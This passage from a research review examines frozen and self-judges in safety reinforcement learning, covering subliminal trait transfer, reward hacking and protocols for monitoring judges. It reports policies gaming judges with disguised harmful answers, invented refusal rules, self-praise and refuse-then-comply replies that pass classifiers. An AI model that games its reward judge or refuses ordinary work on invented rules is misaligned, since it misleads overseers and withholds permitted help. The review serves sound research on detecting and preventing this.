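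To check that the scores caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and trained on

reward = c + α × s

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them, with the run's own judge first. With α = 1, this is the normal reward. With α = 0, both policies in a pair get the same reward. Removing the difference reduced transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in another, and neither remaining value is distinguishable from zero. The policies still moved about as far from their starting point and followed the format equally well. Identical rewards shouldn't produce a consistent difference, so this result is what you would expect, but it does rule out an artefact of the pairing. Doubling the difference had no clear effect.

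The LoRA explanation may not cover these results, because Kim and Choi seem to have trained all of the policy's weights.

### Only a copy passed the preference on

When Kim and Choi had Qwen judge Llama's lists and Llama judge Qwen's, none of the 46 settings showed significant transfer. The precision-weighted average transfer was 0.002, compared with 0.016 when the judge was a copy of the policy. The judges' scores still reflected their preferred animals, but the judges gave higher scores to different lists than a copy did.

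A larger model from the policy's own family didn't detectably pass on the preference either. Kim and Choi took eight settings in which a copy had produced transfer and replaced the copy with 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen judges. None of the 16 combinations gave a significant result. The effect was likely to shrink somewhat anyway, because they had picked settings where the first result was strong. Still, subliminal transfer seems to depend on sharing nearly the same weights, whereas family preference also appears between models of different sizes. Subliminal transfer is therefore a reason to avoid using a copy as the judge, but not to avoid using a larger relative.

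### Rude and harsh judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions a developer might not want. One judge was told in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had 12 settings, with 40 pairs of runs in each.

At the end of training, six settings showed significant transfer, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The clearest result came from Qwen policies that wrote invented words for a harsh judge. They gave more probability to describing themselves as harsh than policies with a gentle judge did, and the difference was significant from step 16 to the end. With a rude judge, the same measure showed a significant difference partway through training but not at the end.

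Kim and Choi say that these dispositions "reach the student's answers", but this refers to the probabilities the policy gives to answers about its own manner. The choices implied by those probabilities moved in the judge's direction by at most one percentage point, and only for Qwen. They report no test of whether the policies replied more rudely or harshly to ordinary requests. The results show that an undesirable trait can pass through scores on unrelated text, but not that users would notice the difference.

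### When the judge chooses in words

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, compared log-probabilities with a more ordinary kind of judging. Both their policy and their judge were Qwen2.5-7B, and a prompt told the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas. In the main experiment, the policy wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. For each list, the researchers calculated

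score = log p(list | animal prompt) − log p(list | neutral prompt)

and made a training pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring lists. They trained one policy with DPO to prefer the first list and another to prefer the second. If the labels carry the judge's preference, the first policy should favour the animal more.

In another experiment, the judge saw two lists and picked the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The researchers averaged over both orders to reduce position bias. They also tried a judge that already had the preference in its weights from training on numbers written by an animal-loving teacher. The table shows the share of 50 questions on which the first policy gave the animal a higher probability than the second did, so 50% means no difference.

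| How the judge chose, and where its preference came from | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, prompt only | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Verdict, prompt only | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Verdict, weights and prompt | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Verdict, weights only | 0% | 58% | 70% |

Magistrali and colleagues conclude that the judge with only a prompt produced no significant separation when it gave verdicts. It produced none in the expected direction, but all three of its figures are below 50%, and the 0% for cats would be a striking reversal if the questions were independent. However, they are 50 versions of one question, apparently put to a single pair of policies, so a small accidental difference between the two policies could decide nearly all of them. The results for altered weights have the same weakness. They suggest that verdicts may pass on a preference for lions or pandas, but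 the cat result is in the opposite direction.

This is mildly reassuring for safety training. The prompt invited the judge to follow its own preferences, which a safety prompt wouldn't do, but the scores still didn't pass on the animal preference as intended.

### How much of this applies to a safety judge

Kim and Choi's reward is unusually sensitive to small biases. The judge's animal accounted for only about 0.4–4% of the effect that its prompt or fine-tuning had on the scores, but with log-probabilities even a tiny bias can change which of two similar lists scores higher. Transfer seems to depend on the order of the scores, since it was about as large when Kim and Choi replaced them with ranks from one to eight. A yes/no judge gives much less information, because eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 ways but can receive only 256 different sets of yes/no verdicts. A slight bias also rarely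 flips a verdict. A reward averaged over many yes/no criteria, like *SIGMA*'s, is somewhere in between.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides the closest related evidence, which also involves probabilities. It found that misalignment can pass from a teacher to a student even if the teacher only scores the tokens the student writes. None of these experiments used safety verdicts as the reward. Kim and Choi's policies were also far smaller than deployed models, and it isn't known whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

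The judges in both studies also had a preference that the policy lacked. A frozen self-judge without an added preference has the same weights as the starting policy, so it has no new preference to pass on, but it can strengthen an existing one. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 5% of its answers to a prompt, and the judge scores those answers 0.1 higher than equally safe ones. With no familiarity bonus and a KL weight of 0.04, the earlier formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.1/0.04), or about 12, which raises its share from 5% to 39%. If the starting model never flattered the user, no reward could raise that share above zero.

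*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that, in training on human preferences, optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traces them to the pretrained models. Even an unaltered copy used as a judge would therefore have such biases, and the policy would start with the same ones.

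A copy with the original weights can still pass on a new preference that comes from its prompt. In half of Kim and Choi's settings, the judge's weights were unchanged and only a short description was added to its prompt. What the prompt mentioned often mattered more than the attitude it expressed. In six settings where they varied the wording, "You love" the animal produced transfer in five, "You hate" it in three, and "You have read about" it in two. A persona or an irrelevant example in a safety judge's prompt could therefore affect its scores in ways the developer didn't intend, and telling the judge to dislike something may not prevent this.

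Fine-tuning the judge, for instance to correct its self-preference, could also give it traits that the policy lacks. Even an untouched copy gradually diverges from the policy as the policy trains. If another part of training removes a habit from the policy, the frozen judge still has it and might favour answers that bring it back, though neither study tested this.

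## What happens to a frozen judge under training pressure

A frozen judge's weights don't change, but its false-pass rate can still rise during training, because training changes the answers it judges. If the judge passes one kind of bad answer more often than other kinds, that kind earns more reward and becomes more common.

### How a small leniency grows

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an identity for the difference between how often a judge approves the policy's answers and how often they are right:

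pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (false-pass rate) − accuracy × (false-fail rate)

The false-fail rate is the share of good answers the judge rejects. In safety training, accuracy would be the share of answers that are safe.

Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge passes 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.47, so the pass rate is 67%. If training raises the share of wrong answers that pass to 90% while accuracy stays at 20%, the gap grows to 0.71 and the pass rate to 91%. The training log would show a large improvement even though the policy is no more accurate. The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so it is at most 0.05 for a policy that is right 95% of the time.

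An invented example shows how the false-pass rate of a fixed judge can climb. The policy answers a jailbreak in three ways:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | How often the judge passes it | Share once blunt answers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntly harmful | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Harmful but disguised | 9% | 90% | about 90% |
| Safe | 1% | 95% | about 10% |

Before training, the judge passes about 13% of harmful answers and about 14% of all answers. GRPO reinforces answers that pass more often than average, so the disguised and safe answers both become more common while the blunt ones disappear. The disguised answers start out nine times as common as the safe ones and keep most of that lead. Once the blunt answers are gone, the remaining harmful answers are all disguised, and the judge passes 90% of them. The overall pass rate rises from 14% to about 90%, but the share of harmful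 answers falls only from 99% to about 90%.

Not every leniency grows like this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a judge that makes random mistakes, and found that

(average advantage of good answers) − (average advantage of bad answers) = J / σ

where J is the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are safe, a perfect judge gives a difference of 2. A judge that passes 95% of safe answers and 10% of harmful ones gives 1.7, and one that passes 30% of harmful ones gives 1.34. Leniency of this kind slows learning but doesn't reverse it unless the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python, accuracy fell only in that case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),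 a review of errors in automatic checkers, derives the same factor J and notes that the group average cancels the false-pass rate itself.

Both results assume that every bad answer is equally likely to pass. The judge in the table has a high J of about 0.82, but its errors are concentrated in one style. In theory the safe answers should still win eventually, since they pass more often than the disguised ones, but only by five percentage points, and the run may well end first. If the judge passed the disguised answers 97% of the time, the safe ones would never catch up.

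The experimental evidence is mixed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built systematic errors into a checker for a simple task and found that learning could slow down, stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of errors. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted well which would happen. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families to write code, using software tests that were too lenient, and the share of false passes didn't grow in any of them. Even there, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance. However, software tests run the program, so they are much harder to fool with persuasive text than a language model is.

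### Which mistake the policy finds first

A judge can have a serious weakness that a policy never exploits, because the policy never writes the kind of answer that would expose it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two quantities that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = (share of the policy's answers with a given flaw) × (judge's false-pass rate for that flaw)

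The expected number of undeserved rewards per training step is the exposure times the number of answers per step. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 1% of answers and passes the judge 80% of the time produces about two undeserved rewards. A flaw that appears in 0.1% of answers and always passes produces about 0.26. The policy should therefore exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge catches it more often.

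Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, mixed with 14 kinds of junk answer that contained no real solution. They then trained it with GRPO against seven different judges. The judges were given the correct answer but still accepted some of the junk. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model's use of an exploit rose sharply. The first exploit to rise had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only six.

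In those main runs, exploits increased sharply only on hard problems, those the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an accepted junk answer is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. For the same reason, a single false pass is especially damaging when all eight answers to a jailbreak are harmful.

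The results show which flaw a policy will find first, but they don't measure how often policies find flaws. Without the planted examples, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the junk patterns, and no exploit became common within 300 steps. Exposure before training also didn't predict what happened later in a run. In several runs, the policy switched from the first flaw to one that the judge accepted even more reliably.

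Lyu and colleagues note that the two factors can rise together when a judge accepts a format the policy favours. A frozen self-judge is an obvious case because, if it is lenient towards familiar text, its false-pass rate will be highest for the kinds of harmful answer the policy already writes most often. Harmful answers are also far more common in an undertrained policy than junk strings are in a mathematics model, so the policy wouldn't need planted examples.

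### A self-judge and two outsiders

Zhou's experiment tested self-judging directly. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Training on 128 questions per round raised the pass rate on the full test set from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

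The judge changed along with the policy in this setup, so it might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had a frozen copy of the starting model judge a sample of the wrong answers. Its false-pass rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers must have become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were tidy, didn't rely on odd formatting, and were shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO.

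Other models then judged the same answers. None of them had played any part in the training.

| Judge | False-pass rate before training | False-pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The bottom row comes from the least affected of three training runs, and the average over all three was 65%.

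Self-preference can't explain most of this. Gemma has no family connection to the policy, yet it accepted slightly more of the wrong answers than the self-judge did, and its false-pass rate also rose. If training had only produced text that Qwen models rate highly, Llama and Gemma should have kept rejecting wrong answers as often as before. The judges also tended to accept the same answers. If their mistakes had been independent, about 47% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by all three, but the actual figure was 55%. Zhou argues that a judge with no reference answer assesses whether an answer looks right, and answers that look right to one model tend to look right to others.

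There may still be some family effect. The three Qwen judges' false-pass rates rose by 20 to 26 percentage points, compared with 9 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. But Gemma already accepted most wrong answers, so its rate had less room to rise. It stopped rejecting about 65% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at first, compared with 73% for the self-judge and only 17% for Llama. Two outside judges are too few to tell whether Llama or Gemma is the exception.

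Using a panel as the reward didn't solve the problem either. Zhou trained the policy with a reward that required all three model families to accept an answer. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the false-pass rate of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A mixed panel reduces favouritism towards one family, but the policy can still learn to exploit weaknesses that its members share.

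The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only about 0.09. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the policy started at 89%. When Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. These results suggest that in safety training the risk is low on requests the policy nearly always handles well and high on jailbreaks that usually succeed.

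### Whether a stronger judge helps

Wang used GRPO and separate frozen judges to train two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. This is closer to the setup this kind of safety training would use. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the larger policy's results after 150 steps.

| Source of reward | Accuracy, start to end | Share of answers accepted, start to end |
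|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 |
| True labels | 0.61 → 0.65 | – |

The top row is the closest case to a frozen self-judge. The judge and policy are the same size and from the same model family, but the judge is the chat version and the policy is the base version fine-tuned on mathematics solutions. By the end, the judge was accepting practically everything, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 0.56, where the largest possible gap at that accuracy is 0.57.

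The related 7-billion-parameter model did much better, with accuracy staying at 0.61, but the judge's acceptance rate still rose by 12 percentage points. On the training problems, its false-pass rate rose from 22% to 54%.

Accuracy could have stayed flat because the policy had nothing left to learn from such a short run, so a control run used true labels as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054 on 500 new problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' verdicts do seem to have kept it from improving. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 with true labels, which isn't distinguishable from zero, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges.

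Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy matters more. A self-judge starts with no lead and may fall behind as the policy improves, so if the lead matters more, self-judging is fragile at any model size. If the judge's own ability matters more, self-judging should become safer as models get better.

The evidence suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. Wang measured ability by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer wrong answers late in training (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. In one planned comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 3-billion-parameter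 judge and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead, but its policy started exploiting it 2.6 times sooner.

Wang acknowledges that twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Several share a policy or a judge, each had only two to four runs, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy. The judges also answered with a single word and the training had no KL penalty, so these runs may show judge hacking at close to its worst. Model family mattered as well as size. Late in training, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy had overcome 37% of the Qwen2.5-7B judge's initial resistance to wrong answers, 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 85% of OLMo-2-7B's.

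*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger models, with a judge that the policy soon overtook. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text that imitated the judge or a reviewer. When the researchers limited the judge's reasoning to weaken it, the exploitation came sooner.

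To address this, they also trained the same policy to play a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and earns reward when the judge agrees. This kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on true labels. The judge may have stayed accurate for longer partly because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early tests with no word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at great length.

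### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on general chat requests. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train three policies with GRPO.

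Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually exploited it, whether the judge had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the exploitation. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, and the problem at first seemed solved.

The most successful policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and then praise its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. Gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the strategy. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and ranked the policy above several much stronger models on a public creative writing benchmark.

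The measuring judge failed in the same way as the training judge, which should worry anyone who plans to check a safety-trained model with one stronger judge. This may be partly because the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and perhaps picked up its weaknesses. When judges practised reasoning without those examples, the models trained against them exploited them in the ordinary way, and gpt-oss-120b gave those models falling scores. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show that judges from other developers would make the same mistake.

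A judge's agreement with the standard, gpt-oss-120b, before training was a poor guide to how it performed under training pressure. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the standard slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). The refusal strategy spread rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter run could have shown no sign of it.

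A rising score can also reflect real improvement and exploitation at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by taking only the criteria that the training judge has newly begun to mark as met and measuring the share that a panel of stronger judges rejects. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel rejects 30, the exploitation rate is 30%. The measure is useful for rewards like *SIGMA*'s, but it relies on the panel not sharing the judge's blind spots.

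### Making the judge answer first

Zhou almost eliminated the false passes by making the judge write its own answer to the problem before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. On a sample of 128 questions, the false-pass rate was 1.2%, down from 71.9% with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself but didn't make it write down an answer before giving a verdict. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, and it seems to have been biased towards that answer when it didn't have to commit to its own first.

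There is a simple reason why this works. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false-pass rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on those problems)

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-pass rate should have been at most 7% if it worked independently. The actual rate of 71.9% shows that it didn't. Zhou also tested a variant in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy was rewarded when the two answers matched. Across three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy didn't rise, though, so the method prevented exploitation without teaching the policy much.

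Committing to its own solution first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. On coding tasks, this made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong, while an 8-billion-parameter judge improved. The main experiment also gave the judge an advantage, because the policy had to answer with its reasoning suppressed, while the same model solved nearly all the problems when judging. A self-judge would usually have no such advantage.

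Harm judgements have no exact equivalent, because there is no single safe answer to match. A judge could write its own reply to the request and compare it with the trained model's reply, but a self-judge that is susceptible to a jailbreak would write a harmful reply and approve others like it. The limit on false passes would still hold in principle, but it would be too high to be useful. For example, if the starting model answers a jailbreak harmfully 80% of the time, the limit is 80%.

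A closer equivalent would be to have the judge state, before it sees any answer, whether the request is harmful and what a safe reply must leave out. *SIGMA* does something similar by writing each task's rubric in advance. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on chat requests, with rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote from the request alone. The rubrics brought the fine-tuned judge's scores slightly closer to gpt-oss-120b's, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

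Asking the judge for a full answer first doesn't seem to be enough either. On the benchmark's harder general questions, GPT-4.1 is told to write its own answer before comparing two others. A policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a different reasoning judge still scored 86.2% on those questions, just behind OpenAI's o3. The important difference is probably that, after the judge commits, Zhou's method checks only whether the answers match. With a rubric or an open comparison, the judge still has to interpret the policy's text, which can influence it.

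However, the judge could label the request before it sees any answer. SDGO's judge labels the request and the answer in the same prompt, so the wording of an answer could change the request's label. The invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment worked in much this way, by making an ordinary request look forbidden. If the judge labelled the request once in advance, all eight answers in a group would share that label and none could change it. The judge would also produce one request label per group instead of eight. This wouldn't help when the request itself misleads the judge or when the judge misses harm in an answer, and none of these studies tried it.

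### Penalties as a brake

A developer can also limit how far the policy goes to satisfy the judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the KL penalty with a penalty on the *gradient*, the direction and size of the change in weights that would raise the reward fastest. Training with the gradient penalty maximises

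average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A long gradient means that a tiny change in the weights would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be like this, because a small change in formatting can turn a rejected answer into an accepted one. In their runs without a penalty, the gradient grew longer just as the policy began to exploit the judge.

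In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models were trained on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge. For the larger policy, the judge seems to have been a copy of the starting model, but it saw the correct answer, which a safety judge can't.

| Penalty | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
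| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost nearly all of its ability at the task. Both penalties prevented this, but neither made up for the judge's errors. With a rule-based checker in place of the judge, the same policy reached 72.4% with the KL penalty and 75.7% with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty also adds little training time. In one experiment, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took over seven seconds.

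The evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. It rescued the larger policy here but barely helped the smaller one. When Liu and colleagues tried KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy eventually exploited the judge at every setting.

The earlier formula for the ideal policy, without the familiarity bonus, suggests why. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and the starting model writes the exploit once in a million answers. At a KL weight of 0.1, the ideal policy writes the exploit about 2% of the time. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, it writes the exploit almost every time. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact numbers, and a policy that never writes the exploit during training can't learn it. But if the policy does find the exploit, a KL penalty of ordinary strength only delays it.

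The penalty may also be absent on harmful prompts, where it is most needed. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen et al.) applies it only to benign prompts, so it doesn't slow the policy's shift toward a kind of harmful answer that the judge mistakenly approves.

Ackermann and colleagues warn of a different weakness in the gradient penalty, which could favour a mistake in the reward if the mistake is so broad that small changes to the policy don't affect the score. They saw no such case in their experiments. But a frozen self-judge could produce one if it consistently passes a whole style of harmful answer that the policy already tends to write.

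## Checking the judge before, during and after training

A policy can learn to fool a frozen judge that did well in every test before training, so the developer has to keep checking the judge throughout the run. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose a four-stage protocol: fix the judge's question and threshold, test it on labelled answers, track its errors while the policy trains, and have people audit the results. They built the protocol around Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text, and also applied the first three stages to WildGuard, an open classifier for harmful content. Neither judge was a copy of the policy, so using the protocol for a self-judge goes beyond what they tested, and a self-judge could do better or worse than their figures suggest.

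A self-judge can give a probability too. The training program asks whether the answer is harmful and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the judge's next word:

p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The judge's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. With a threshold of 0.93, a p of 0.04 is a confident pass, a p of 0.98 is a confident flag, and a p of 0.30 is uncertain. Some developers send only the uncertain answers to a stronger back-up judge, which saves money. But the back-up judge then never checks a *confident miss*, a harmful answer that the first judge confidently passes.

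### Before training: which way the judge errs

The developer first fixes the wording of the question and the threshold. Lee, Moon and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled answers, which was 0.93 for Jev and 0.99 for WildGuard. The choice is noisy with so few answers. For a later version of Jev, one or two answers would have moved the threshold to 0.86, so they kept 0.93.

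They then tested Jev on other answers that people had labelled. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers in the WildGuardTest collection, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident mistakes were the kind that reward harm. Overall accuracy hides this because most of the answers were harmless, which made about 98% of Jev's confident verdicts on this test correct.

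Two guard classifiers missed many of the same harmful answers as Jev. When each judge could treat the same share of answers as uncertain, Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed only about three or four. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful answers but made 63% of all answers uncertain.

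The labelled answers for a self-judge should include some from the policy itself, because a public collection only shows how the judge treats other models' writing. The developer can also test for self-preference with several hundred harmful answers from the policy and as many from an unrelated model. The developer needs to repeat the tests whenever it refreshes the judge or edits the judge's prompt. This is cheap once the labels exist. Running the new version of Jev on 4,324 answers cost 14 cents. The new version agreed with the old one on at least 98% of answers in each dataset and still had 29 confident misses.

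A judge that applies a rubric needs a similar test. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and, before training, checked that a judge using them ranked good and bad rewrites in the order the experts preferred.

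### Predicting the first exploit

The error rates on labelled answers don't show which mistakes the policy will exploit. Zhou suggests a rough estimate of the overall risk:

risk = (judge's false-pass rate) × (share of the policy's answers that are bad)

Suppose a judge passes 10% of harmful answers, and the policy answers 80% of a set of jailbreaks harmfully. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated risk of 0.08. If the judge passes 30% of harmful answers on another set of requests, but the policy gives harmful answers only 5% of the time, the estimated risk is 0.015. These estimates are useful only for ranking settings by risk.

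A developer can use the exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues to predict which exploit will come first. It multiplies how often the policy writes a flawed kind of answer by how often the judge passes it. The researchers recorded predictions for ten further runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw to spread in all six runs where they planted two flaws, and in three of the four where they blocked one flaw with a rule. When they blocked a flaw that had spread first in an earlier run, the policy exploited another one 10 or 20 steps later, so patching a known weakness does not remove the need for a better judge.

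They also tested a refinement. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so a flaw spreads only if the judge passes it more often than the average answer. If s is the flaw's share of the policy's answers, f its false-pass rate and q the share of all answers that pass, the refined score is

s × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose a judge passes 30% of all answers to a set of jailbreaks. Harmful numbered instructions make up 20% of the answers and pass 4% of the time, while harmful short stories make up 3% and pass 70% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the instructions receive about two undeserved rewards and the stories about five. The refined scores are −0.11 for the instructions and +0.03 for the stories, so training should discourage the instructions and encourage the stories, even though the instructions are far more common at the start.

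Such forecasts are limited because a developer can estimate exposure only for kinds of harmful answer that someone has thought of. Lyu and colleagues, for example, worked from a list of 14 known flaws. Wang also tried to use measurements made before training to predict how badly policies would exploit three new judges, but the result was inconclusive. Judges can also get worse at their task as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

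### During training: the share and the amount of harm that passes

The developer next needs to know whether the policy is moving its harmful answers to where the judge can't detect them. Lee, Moon and colleagues track two numbers, both based on answers to harmful prompts:

share = (harmful answers the judge confidently passes) / (all harmful answers)

amount = (harmful answers the judge confidently passes) / (all answers)

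The two can move in opposite directions, as these invented counts show. Each row covers 1,000 answers.

| Stage of training | Harmful answers | Harmful answers confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 150 | 15 | 10% | 1.5% |
| Late, first scenario | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Late, second scenario | 120 | 36 | 30% | 3.6% |

In the first scenario, the share doubles but the amount falls by more than half. Training has reduced both the harm the judge detects and the harm it misses, but the detected harm has fallen faster. The researchers call this *concentration*. In the second scenario, which they call *escape*, the policy writes more harmful answers that the judge passes than it did at the start. The share rises in both scenarios, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

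They compare the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 and calculate a 95% interval for the change in the amount. If the interval is entirely below zero, the judge passes this stage. If it is entirely above zero, the developer should change the judge or the form of the reward. If it includes zero, people have to examine the answers.

Measuring judges decide which answers count as harmful, because the reward judge can't count the harmful answers it misses. A system's own error figures can be very misleading, as Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) show in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. In the systems they studied, a cheap verifier decides which of a small model's answers to accept. Error rates calculated using the verifier stayed at 3% while the true error rate rose as high as 32%.

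Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and measured harm mainly with Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier. In 11 runs, the reward for an answer to a harmful prompt was one minus Jev's probability of harm. The number of harmful answers that Jev passed fell in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. The protocol required a human audit of the other four, but the researchers audited only two. In one of the main Llama runs, harmful answers that Jev passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers, while their share of all harmful answers rose from 14% to 18%. That share rose in most of the other runs too. Training therefore reduced harm despite Jev's blind spot, but the remaining harm was harder for Jev to detect.

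The runs with WildGuard as the judge were less reassuring. The amount of passed harm stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard, but rose in both runs according to a second measuring judge, gpt-oss-120b. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed the problem.

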